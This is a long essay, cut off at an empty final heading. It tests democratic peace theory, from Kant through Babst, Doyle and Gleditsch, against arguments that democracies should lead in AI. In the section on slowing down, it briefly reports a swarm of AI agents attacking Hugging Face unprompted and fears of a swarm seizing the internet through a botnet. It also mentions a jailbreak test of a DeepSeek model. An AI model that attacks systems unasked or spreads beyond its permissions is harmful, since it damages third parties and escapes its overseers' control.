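# Democratic Peace Theory as an Argument for Democratic Leadership in AI

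## What the democratic peace finding says

The democratic peace is the finding that democracies rarely or never go to war with each other. The name also covers political scientists' explanations for it. Britain and France, the usual example, fought each other for centuries but have not done so since both acquired freely elected governments. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a research brief from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, describes the pattern as one of the few regularities in international relations that resemble a law. Political scientists still disagree about why it holds.

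Governments have long used the finding as a reason to promote democracy abroad. More recently, people have used it, sometimes by name but often implicitly, to argue that democracies should lead in advanced AI because their lead would make the world more stable. Whether it supports that argument depends on which of several quite different claims they have in mind.

### From Kant to Russett

The idea is much older than the evidence for it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant set out three "definitive articles" for a lasting peace. Every state should have a republican constitution, by which he meant representative government with the executive separate from the legislature. The law of nations should rest on a federation of free states. Foreigners should have a right of hospitality, meaning they can arrive in another country and seek to trade or exchange ideas without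 meeting hostility.

People mostly remember Kant's argument about republics. Citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate because they do the fighting, pay the costs and carry the debt afterwards, whereas a ruler who owns the state gives up none of his banquets or hunts and can go to war on a whim. Kant also thought the peace might spread if one powerful and enlightened people formed a republic and other states gradually joined it in a league. He wanted the league to have no power to command its members.

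Modern writers often credit Kant with founding democratic peace theory, which is only half right. He thought that democracy in the strict sense, where the whole people both makes the laws and carries them out, was necessarily a despotism. He also thought that peace required more than republics. In *Kant's theory of peace*, the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld reads him as holding that the republican constitution, the league of states and respect for the rights of foreigners are intrinsically connected.

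Dean Babst's *Elective Governments* (1964) was the first systematic count of wars between elected governments. Babst took his wars from a list by the political scientist Quincy Wright, who included any war that involved more than 50,000 troops or that created or destroyed states, moved territory or changed governments. The list has 116 such wars between 1789 and 1941, with 438 participants. Babst counted a government as freely elected if voters regularly chose the legislature from at least two opposing options, the voters or that legislature put the executive in office, there was a secret ballot with some freedom of speech and press, and the country was independent when the war began. He found no war between two such governments. He found many wars between elected governments and autocracies, and some between elected governments and their own colonies, which he called a serious weakness and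 set aside.

Babst used the world wars to check whether the absence of war between elected governments could be luck. Thirty-three independent states took part in the First World War, making 33 × 32 / 2 = 528 possible pairs, of which 72 (about 14 per cent) were at war. Ten of the states had elected governments. They formed 45 pairs, so at the same rate about six pairs should have been at war, but none was. For the Second World War he counted 52 states and 1,326 pairs, of which 103 (about 8 per cent) were at war. The 14 elected governments formed 91 pairs, so about seven should have been at war, but again none was. He judged both gaps significant at the 1 per cent level.

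Babst's test is weaker than it looks. Michael Doyle pointed out in *Liberalism and World Politics* (1986) that it assumes any two nations were equally likely to fight, and that assumption fits Babst's table badly. Five of the ten elected governments he lists for the First World War are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. They belonged to one empire and went to war together, so the absence of war between them is very little evidence that elections prevent war.

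Babst's article attracted little notice at first. Doyle, a political scientist, gave the idea the form most people now know, beginning with *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983). He listed the world's liberal regimes since the eighteenth century, compared them with a list of international wars since 1816, and concluded that "constitutionally secure liberal states have yet to engage in war with one another". He called this evidence preliminary, noting that war between any two given states in any given year is unlikely anyway. He was more impressed that liberal states kept ending up on the same side in world wars. Italy, for instance, entered the First World War against its former allies, Germany and Austria-Hungary.

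Doyle argued that liberal states have made a separate peace only among themselves. They have fought numerous wars with nonliberal states, including colonial wars of expansion, and in his words they "display striking distrust in dealings with powerful nonliberal states". People who cite him for the peace among liberal states tend to omit the wars and distrust.

According to the Democracy Action Lab, Bruce Russett's 1993 book *Grasping the Democratic Peace* confirmed that democracies had not gone to war with each other since 1815. It attributed this to democratic habits of compromise and to institutions that slow down the decision to fight.

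### How researchers count wars and democracies

Most research since then looks at pairs of states, called dyads, year by year. A data set has one row for each pair in each year, so France and Germany in 1913 is one row and France and Germany in 1914 is another. For every row, the researcher records whether the two states fought, whether both were democracies (a condition called joint democracy), and other things that might matter, such as whether they shared a border or an alliance. The researcher then tests whether war breaks out less often in the rows with joint democracy than in otherwise similar rows.

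Researchers usually take their data on wars from the Correlates of War project, which normally counts a conflict as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year. Because wars are so rare, many researchers also study militarized disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of military force between states, including wars. There are roughly thirty disputes for every war, so studying them provides a larger sample.

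The two main sources of data on democracy are Polity and V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy). Polity scores each state on a democracy scale and an autocracy scale for every year since 1800. Researchers usually subtract the autocracy score from the democracy score, which gives a result from −10 to +10, and commonly count a state as a democracy if it scores at least +6 or +7. V-Dem relies on a large network of country experts and scores states between 0 and 1. Many studies then give each pair of states the score of its less democratic member.

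All of this requires cut-offs, and these determine which awkward cases count. If a democracy is any state with an elected legislature that controls taxes, the United States and Britain both qualify in the War of 1812, and the finding has an early exception. Babst also asked who picks the executive, and Britain fails that test because the king still dictated the choice of prime minister until about 1832. Doyle likewise counts Britain as liberal only from the Reform Act of 1832. Babst's definition also includes a secret ballot, which American states only began to adopt in the late 1880s. Applied to the letter, it would exclude the United States for much of the nineteenth century, but Babst counted the country as an elected government from 1789. Stricter definitions remove exceptions by leaving fewer democracies to observe.

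Spain in 1898 is harder to dismiss as a counterexample than Britain in 1812. When it fought the United States it had a parliament, rival parties and votes for all adult men, a wider franchise than Britain had at the time. But the two main parties took turns in office by arrangement, and whichever government was in power managed the elections to get the result it wanted. Doyle does not count Spain as liberal before 1978. According to the Democracy Action Lab, the political scientist John Owen argues that in cases like 1812 and 1898, either the two sides did not see each other as liberal democracies or they lacked genuinely liberal features. That may be true of 1898, but it makes the democratic peace claim harder to test, since countries heading for war seldom think well of each other's institutions.

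The case of Finland shows how the definition of war affects the finding. Britain declared war on Finland in December 1941 because Finland was fighting the Soviet Union alongside Germany, but Britain and Finland barely fought each other. Under a definition that requires 1,000 deaths in fighting between the two countries, this was not a war. Babst counted declarations of war, so he had to explain the case another way. He argued that Finland had already lost its independence, given the German divisions moving about in its north. This is a stretch, since Finland kept its own parliament, government and army throughout. Doyle lists Finland as continuously liberal from 1919.

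Germany in 1914 is the case that matters most, because if it was a democracy, the First World War was a war between democracies. Germany had a parliament elected by universal male suffrage and largely had the rule of law. Doyle calls it a difficult case and treats it as liberal in its domestic affairs, but he leaves it off his list because the emperor appointed the chancellor, had direct authority over the army and played an active role in foreign policy. Babst gave much the same reason. This is a fair criterion for a theory about who decides on war, and it also excludes Britain in 1812.

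Doyle's other exclusions look more like ways to remove inconvenient cases. He requires a regime to have lasted three years, which excludes a clash between Peru and Ecuador soon after both had become liberal. He also leaves out covert interventions, such as the American effort to undermine Salvador Allende's elected government in Chile.

Every scholar who drew these lines already knew which wars had happened, so there is some reason to suspect that the lines were drawn to exclude exceptions. This most weakens the claim that democracies never go to war with each other, which a single agreed exception would refute. The claim that they rarely do is consistent with all of the cases above, though critics also dispute whether the rarity is statistically meaningful and whether democracy causes it.

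### Three versions of the claim

The dyadic version of the democratic peace is that democracies are peaceful towards other democracies. The monadic version is that democracies are more peaceful in general. The systemic version is that a world with more democracies has less war. People easily switch from one version to another, but none of them entails either of the others.

In a hypothetical world of three countries, Arden and Belmont are democracies and Corvia is an autocracy. Over fifty years, Arden and Belmont never fight each other, but they jointly attack Corvia three times. The dyadic version is true in this world because the only pair of democracies has stayed at peace. The monadic version is false because each democracy has been in as many wars as the autocracy, and the democracies started all of them.

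Explaining the gap between the dyadic and systemic versions takes some arithmetic. Suppose there are ten states, and that a pair of democracies never fights, a pair of autocracies fights once a century on average, and a mixed pair fights twice a century. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Democracies out of ten | Autocratic pairs | Mixed pairs | Democratic pairs | Expected wars per century |
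|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 4 | 15 | 24 | 6 | 63 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 21 | 45 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |

The dyadic version holds perfectly in every row, but as democracy spreads, the expected number of wars rises before it falls. This world doesn't become more peaceful than it was with no democracies until it has eight. This happens because mixed pairs fight more often than autocratic pairs. If they didn't, each new democracy after the first would reduce the expected number of wars.

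The monadic and systemic versions don't imply the others either. If democracies were half as warlike as other states overall but still occasionally fought one another, the monadic version would be true and the dyadic version false. If democracies were the most peaceful states but their growing number frightened the remaining autocracies into more wars, the monadic version would be true without the systemic one. And a world with more democracies might have less war for some other reason, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, even if its democracies fought as often as other states, including against each other.

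Real data also give different results for each version. A 1989 study by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali, as summarised by the Democracy Action Lab, looked at individual countries, pairs of countries and the whole international system between 1816 and 1976. Individual democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes. Pairs of democracies rarely went to war and had fewer disputes. Periods with a larger share of democratic pairs had fewer wars but more conflicts overall, so whether the system was more peaceful in those periods depends on whether one counts wars or all conflicts.

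Babst's early work already moved between the monadic, dyadic and systemic versions of the claim. He assumed that the general public does not want war if it can choose, which is a monadic idea, as is Kant's point about citizens who must pay for their wars. But Babst tested the dyadic version. In his last lines, he recommended that diplomats help speed the growth in the number of elected governments, which makes sense as a way of preventing war only if the systemic version is true.

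The dyadic version has by far the best evidence behind it, but it implies nothing about whether the United States and China will fight, because only one of them is a democracy. Anyone who expects an American lead in AI to keep the peace with China because America is a democracy must rely on the monadic version, or on the systemic version plus some reason to think the lead would produce more democracies.

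## The case that a democratic lead in AI would keep the peace

The most detailed plan for a democratic lead in AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He has a financial interest in the plan, since Anthropic would gain if governments held back its Chinese competitors. But unlike many politicians who want the same lead, he gives reasons for it.

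The plan first appeared in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would try to be the first to build what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work on their own for weeks and run in millions of copies. It would do this by securing the supply of chips, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) while sharing AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. He expects that as more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would decide they were better off taking the same deal than having to "fight a superior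 foe".

He calls this the "entente strategy", after the title of a paper that RAND, an American think tank, had not yet published. Max Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that other supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He is alluding to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who thought at the time that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei discusses this under the heading "Peace and governance" but does not mention the democratic peace there. The nearest link is Fukuyama, who drew on Doyle's work in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) to argue that liberal democracies do not fight each other. Amodei takes up Fukuyama's idea that democracy would triumph but not his claim about war, so anyone who finds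 the democratic peace in Amodei's plan is supplying a premise he does not state. Amodei does say that economic development tends to lead to democracy and peace, but he calls this "a very loose trend" and sees no strong reason to think AI will advance either by itself.

Anders Corr, the publisher of the *Journal of Political Risk*, comes closer to promising peace outright. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025) describes a plan in which democracies would offer China the benefits of AI only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and Chinese citizens would bring about democracy themselves. Corr does not name the theory either. In his version, peace comes before democracy, because the democracies make it a condition of sharing AI's benefits.

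### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole argument from a democratic lead to a more peaceful world. A reconstruction that tries to make it as strong as possible has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI will be the main source of military and economic power, so a country with a clear lead in it could defeat a country without one.
2. The realistic alternatives to a democratic lead are a lead for an autocracy, most likely China, or a close race between the two sides.
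3. If democracies have a clear lead, autocracies will not attack them or their allies, because they would lose.
4. Democracies with a clear lead will not use it to start wars.
5. A democratic lead will cause more countries to become democracies.
6. Democracies rarely or never go to war with each other.
7. Therefore, a democratic lead would make war less likely than either of the alternatives would.

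The argument is stronger than it first appears because its conclusion is a comparison. Its supporters need only show that the world would be safer with democracies ahead in AI than with the Chinese Communist Party ahead or nobody clearly ahead, not that democracies are peaceful in absolute terms.

Premises 3 to 6 contain three routes to peace. In deterrence, superior strength stops autocracies from attacking. In restraint, democracies don't abuse their strength. In spread, the number of democracies grows, and they don't fight each other. Spread relies on the dyadic version of the democratic peace, and restraint relies on the monadic version. Deterrence needs neither, since an autocracy would be just as reluctant to attack a stronger autocracy.

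### Deterring autocracies

Amodei relies mainly on deterrence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If the gap were that wide, an autocracy that far behind would have nothing to gain from starting a war.

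Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), doubts that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with powerful AI, which might find nuclear submarines, disable the satellites that detect launches or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. He does not think that weaker countries could rely on defensive technology either, because good enough defences would require comparable AI. He also worries that the leader could keep widening its lead, since each generation of AI helps to build the next. He concludes that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and that a coalition that dominated AI could contain them as well as defend itself.

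Amodei's doubts about nuclear weapons make premise 4 much more important, because an AI lead that could overcome another country's nuclear deterrent would also allow democracies to disarm China or Russia. A stronger case for deterrence therefore makes the argument depend more on how democracies would choose to use their strength.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case for deterrence by describing two possible futures. In the better one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Anthropic calls this lead "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and expects it to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China is quicker to put them to use, and its military hackers have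 got further into infrastructure in most of the world.

Anthropic calls a neck-and-neck race "destabilizing", and the reasons it gives are mostly about safety. Companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. These are good reasons to avoid a close race, but they don't show that a close race makes war more likely than a large lead does.

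These scenarios illustrate what Anthropic expects but are not evidence for it. The nearest precedent for such a one-sided lead is probably the American nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949. In those years the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, but it blockaded West Berlin and kept working on its own bomb. The monopoly may have prevented an invasion, but it brought very little cooperation, whereas Anthropic expects an AI lead to prevent attacks and bring cooperation.

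In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard accepts that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression. But he asks which capabilities they should lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in the best models would turn into military domination. He also points out that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter in war. Amodei's image of Marines and swordsmen depends on a lead in models quickly becoming a lead in weapons, and factories could be a bottleneck. If they are, China's manufacturing capacity could make up for some of the gap in AI.

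Deterrence was also central to the best-known earlier version of the argument, *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and, once it was clearly winning, offer China a deal. China would accept rules on proliferation and safety in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its internal affairs. Aschenbrenner therefore expected stability with the Chinese government still in place, whereas Amodei hopes that AI will eventually favour democracy everywhere.

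Governments and other laboratories usually say less about peace. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to sustain American global dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. That December, Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that American military and economic leadership might depend on winning at the AI frontier.

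According to Sweta Kumari in *AI slow down* (2026), Trump opposes slowing AI development because "whoever wins AI wins". This argument does not depend on the United States being a democracy, so a Chinese official could use the same sentence to argue for a Chinese lead.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, which might seem to conflict with the aim of staying ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

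By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to check them. He does not mean stopping training. He proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
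- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei insists that the United States can do this without giving up its lead. To keep that lead, he supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He had already defended the chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* as a way to keep democracies ahead.

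On this view, a lead gives democracies time to work on safety. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and slow to two-thirds of their usual pace for 18 months while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Americans make 12 months' worth of progress and the Chinese make 18, so the lead shrinks to 6 months. If the lead had been only 3 months, the Chinese companies would have caught up halfway through. Someone who cares only about accidents, not war, therefore has a reason to want a large lead.

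The difficulty is getting China to agree to slow down as well. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a university in Belgium, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The model has four parameters: the gap in capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. It produces four possible outcomes: both sides pause; both race; both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat; or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

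Amodei worries about the last of these worlds, and his remedy is to cut off the laggard's chips. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would hurt it more. A larger prize for the winner also narrows the range of agreements that both sides would rationally keep. This creates a tension in Amodei's position, because if AI would give the winner an advantage like that of Marines over swordsmen, the prize is enormous and neither side has much reason to slow down unless it is very afraid of losing control.

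A limit on how fast AI improves itself would also be hard to verify. Amodei models this limit on SALT, the arms control talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. As The New Indian Express points out, satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The speed limit is the third, so this problem affects the two most ambitious levels.

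In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who, like Anthropic's CEO, call it a "grave danger" and "militarily existential".

### Trusting democracies with the lead

Deterrence prevents only the wars that autocracies would otherwise start. A coalition strong enough to defeat anyone could also start wars of its own, and premise 4 is the assumption that it wouldn't. Supporters of the argument defend this premise least.

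In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of actors who might misuse it, behind the Chinese Communist Party. He compares democracies to an immune system, which we need but can turn on the body. He worries mainly that democratic governments will use AI against their own citizens. He proposes that they use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", but it isn't clear that this would rule out attacking an autocracy. He also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which an autocracy would probably not see as defensive.

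The principles Amodei proposes for the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* have the same gap. Members would defend each other, share chips and reject AI-powered repression, but the principles don't include a promise not to attack countries outside the coalition.

An attempt to fill the gap could start with Kant's argument that citizens who bear the costs of a war will hesitate to begin one. In a democracy, courts, legislatures and a free press can also expose or obstruct a war. And because Amodei's coalition would consist of sovereign states, its members might restrain each other. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that a democratic lead is less dangerous than an autocratic one. But AI might weaken some of these restraints, since a country that fights with drones needs fewer of its citizens to risk their lives. Doyle's finding that liberal states have fought many wars against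 nonliberal ones is also a serious problem for any argument that relies on restraint.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, so the way to judge whether a state threatens others is to ask whether it is aggressive. A defender of a democratic lead can reply that autocracies are more likely to be aggressive, but that is the monadic version of the democratic peace and needs its own evidence.

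### Turning autocracies into democracies

The spread route appears mainly in *Machines of Loving Grace* and in Corr's article. Amodei thinks AI could favour democracy everywhere once democracies control the most powerful systems, for two main reasons. Better health, education and living standards have tended to promote democracy, at least to some extent. Free information may also undermine dictators, who survive partly by keeping people from realising how many others share their discontent. He imagines everyone carrying a device that dictators could not block or censor, with an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

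Even if this happened, a partial spread would not necessarily bring peace, as the ten-state example above showed. Amodei's later proposal, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also requires less of new members. It would admit "less naturally aligned" countries that met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes that the whole world would eventually join. A country could presumably meet the AI standards without holding free elections, in which case the democratic peace would not cover it.

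The table shows where each writer's expectation of stability comes from.

| Text | Route to stability | Part played by the democratic peace |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Deterrence, then a bargain | None, since China keeps its government |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Deterrence and spread | Unstated, but the hope that democracy spreads invites it |
| Corr, January 2025 | Deterrence and payment, then spread | Little, since peace comes before democracy |
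| Amodei, January 2026 | Deterrence | The monadic version, if readers are to trust the coalition |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Deterrence and leverage | The same |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Deterrence, with some hope of spread | The same, plus the dyadic version if members become democracies |

### Reasons that do not depend on peace

Amodei probably wants democracies to lead mainly because he fears repression. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei thinks AI would remove this limit. It could read everyone's communications, list everyone who disagrees with the government and send drones after them. Anthropic points out that Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and that China exports such technology to other autocrats.

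This concern would remain even in a world without war. Amodei imagines a balance of power in which several blocs have powerful AI and none can conquer the others, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each bloc could still repress its own population, and he thinks those regimes would be very hard to overthrow.

A democracy can also want a lead in AI to avoid conquest, whether or not it believes that its own strength will make the world more peaceful. It can likewise want democratically elected governments to set the rules for AI, as Anthropic does, for reasons other than peace. Anthropic also argues that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. It says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a model from the Chinese company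 DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

All of these reasons would still hold if the democratic peace were false or did not apply to China. The claim that the lead would be good for everyone's security, including that of countries outside the coalition, would be weakened most. The remaining reasons would not always justify the same policy. Self-defence requires enough strength to defeat an attack, which may be much less than the "robust military superiority" in the original plan. An American lead also does little by itself for people living under surveillance in China. To help them, the coalition would have to use its strength to pressure the Chinese government or deny that government the chips it needs.

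## The case that a growing coalition of democracies would end war

If democracies never fight each other, a world made up only of democracies would have no wars between states. This argument is bolder than the one for a democratic lead in AI, but it assumes less. It needs only the dyadic version of the theory, which covers relations between democracies. It doesn't require democracies to leave autocracies alone, because no autocracies would remain, and it doesn't require any democracy to be stronger than the rest.

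The argument goes back to Kant's league of republics. Doyle used Kant's phrase "pacific union" for the separate peace among liberal states and suggested that global peace was possible if the union kept growing. Amodei's "eternal 1991" and his later hope that the whole world will join the coalition look like modern versions of this idea. But Amodei does not claim that a worldwide coalition would end war, and democratic peace theory would support that claim only if every member were a democracy.

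Even in a fully democratic world, war would end only if democracies never fought each other. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs. If each pair fought once in 100,000 years on average, there would still be a war about every five years. Two centuries of data on a much smaller number of democracies are not enough to distinguish that rate from zero. If democracies do fight each other, but rarely, the argument supports only a large reduction in war.

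Democratic peace theory also covers only wars between states. In *Peace and Democracy* (2008), the Norwegian peace researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch counts 231 armed conflicts between 1946 and 2005 that killed more than 25 people in battle in a single year, most of them inside one country. He thinks full democracy would reduce internal conflict too, because citizens who can vote a government out have less reason to rebel. But countries that are only half democratic have more internal conflict than strict autocracies, where nobody can organise an opposition.

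### Whether AI would make China a democracy

The case still needs an explanation of where the new democracies would come from. Corr's article on China offers one, but it is a short commentary with no data on whether access to information has made countries democratic in the past. Corr hopes that AI will defeat censorship, and also suggests that the Chinese government might lift censorship itself, and perhaps accept democratic reforms, in exchange for the medical and economic benefits of AI. Corr says the plan could work if democracies secure a monopoly over the most powerful AI, which he thought might arrive in as little as five years.

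Democracies do not currently have a monopoly on AI. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, that the American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The evidence on censorship is also discouraging. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, reports that powerful AI systems now help the Chinese authorities censor public and private communication. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* adds that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. This matters because citizens who learn about democracy from a chatbot still have to find other people to act with.

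Corr's side has some support. Truex writes in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* that some optimists expect chatbots to undermine dictators because they are difficult to censor. Developers have already retrained a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship. But people made similar predictions about the internet, and Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, two scholars whom Ding quotes, note that it failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. They are equally sceptical that a Chinese-style internet would make free countries repressive. Amodei himself thinks the internet has probably helped autocrats.

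Corr's idea of offering China cures and economic growth in exchange for reform seems even weaker. Most Chinese people would gain a great deal, but the leaders who would have to accept the offer could lose power by doing so.

Even if Corr is right and China becomes a democracy, war might not become less likely. The effect depends partly on how many other countries are democracies by then.

### The arithmetic of the path

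In the ten-state example, war rose before it fell as democracy spread. A formula shows where the peak comes. Let p be the share of states that are democracies. With a large number of states, a pair picked at random has probability p² of being two democracies, 2p(1 − p) of being mixed and (1 − p)² of being two autocracies. Suppose that these pairs have war rates of 0.1, 2 and 1 respectively, so that a world with no democracies has a total of 1. The rates are invented for illustration. The total amount of war is then:

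0.1p² + 2 × 2p(1 − p) + 1 × (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 2.9p²

This total rises to about 1.35 when 34 per cent of states are democracies. It returns to 1 at 69 per cent and falls to 0.1 when every state is a democracy.

One country's transition explains the hump. When an autocracy becomes a democracy, its rate of war with each existing democracy falls by 1.9, from 2 to 0.1, while its rate with each remaining autocracy rises by 1, from 1 to 2. If p is the share of other states that are democracies, the change reduces war overall only when 1.9p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be more than 34 per cent.

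The formula also shows why the hump depends on mixed pairs fighting more than autocratic ones. At p = 0, the slope of the total is twice the mixed rate minus twice the autocratic rate, so the total rises at first if the mixed rate is higher and falls at first if it is lower. The table varies only the mixed rate.

| Share of democracies | Total if mixed rate is 1 | Total if mixed rate is 2 | Total if mixed rate is 3 |
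|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 1.28 | 1.78 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the world becomes more peaceful than it was with no democracies only once about 82 per cent of states are democracies.

Democracies made up as much as 46 per cent of states in the two centuries to 2000, on one common measure. With a mixed rate of 2, that share is already past the point at which war peaks, so each new democracy would reduce the amount of war, although it would stay above its starting level for some time.

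However, most wars are between neighbours, so Gleditsch thinks the share of democracies in a region probably matters more than the share in the world. He suggests that Europe may already have enough democracies that adding more would reduce war. In the Middle East, a new democracy might look like a challenge to neighbouring autocracies and provoke a war.

China has land borders with 14 countries. Suppose that India, Mongolia, Nepal and Bhutan are democracies and the other ten are autocracies. If China became a democracy, the rates above imply that its risk of war would fall by 1.9 with each of the four and rise by 1 with each of the ten, for a total rise of 2.4. If Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines, its democratic neighbours across the sea, are also counted, its total risk would instead fall by 5.2. The second count is probably more relevant because it includes Taiwan, but the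 result depends heavily on which neighbours are counted and on rates that nobody has measured with much confidence.

### Whether the hump is real

*Peace and Democracy* (1997), by Nils Petter Gleditsch and Håvard Hegre, makes the best-known case for the hump, in which war rises and then falls as democracy spreads. Most scholars had assumed that peace between democracies would make the whole system peaceful. The paper combines two findings that were widely accepted at the time: democracies rarely or never fight each other, and they take part in wars about as often as other states do. If both are true, a democracy and an autocracy must be more likely to fight each other than two autocracies are, so war must rise and then fall with the number of these mixed pairs.

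Suppose that 30 per cent of states are democracies and that the rate of war is still 0.1 between two democracies and 1 between two autocracies. If m is the mixed rate, a democracy's average rate of war with other states is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7m, and an autocracy's is 0.3m + 0.7 × 1. These are equal only if m is about 1.7. Since democracies hardly ever fight each other, they would match the autocracies' record only by fighting autocracies more often than autocracies fight each other.

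The same calculation shows that democracies cannot keep fighting as often as autocracies if their share of states keeps growing. Once half of all states are democracies, no value of m makes the two averages equal, and democracies must be in fewer wars than autocracies on average. The evidence that democracies fight as often as other states comes mostly from periods when they were a minority.

The historical evidence for the hump is thin. Gleditsch compared the share of countries that were democracies with the share taking part in interstate wars in each year from 1816 to 2002, and found what he calls "tentative support" for a rise and then a fall. The data come from a single world history, and the world wars dominate it. According to Gleditsch, the six deadliest interstate wars since 1815 all began when one non-democracy attacked another, and democracies tended to join later. They also tended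 to bring allies. The Netherlands suffered about 100 casualties in the Korean War, but it counts as a country at war just as Korea does. Some of the rise may therefore reflect large alliances rather than more conflicts between democracies and autocracies.

James Lee Ray, an American political scientist, objected more generally in *Does Democracy Cause Peace* (1998) that studies of the whole international system, including Gleditsch and Hegre's, tended to overlook the problems of moving between levels of analysis. A correlation between the number of democracies and the amount of war doesn't show that the democracies were the ones fighting.

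The arithmetic also assumes that each kind of pair has a fixed rate of war, which may understate the benefit of a growing coalition. Gates and Hegre (1999), in *Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics*, argue that democratic rules and norms become more common in international relations as democracies multiply. War might still increase at first, but beyond a certain threshold the spread of norms would reinforce the peace. Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, found in data from 1885 to 1992 that high levels of democracy and trade in the world as a whole made disputes less likely for all pairs of states, including pairs with no democracy. If that is right, the mixed rate should fall as the coalition grows, and the hump would be lower or might disappear.

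### Whether democracies would stay friends

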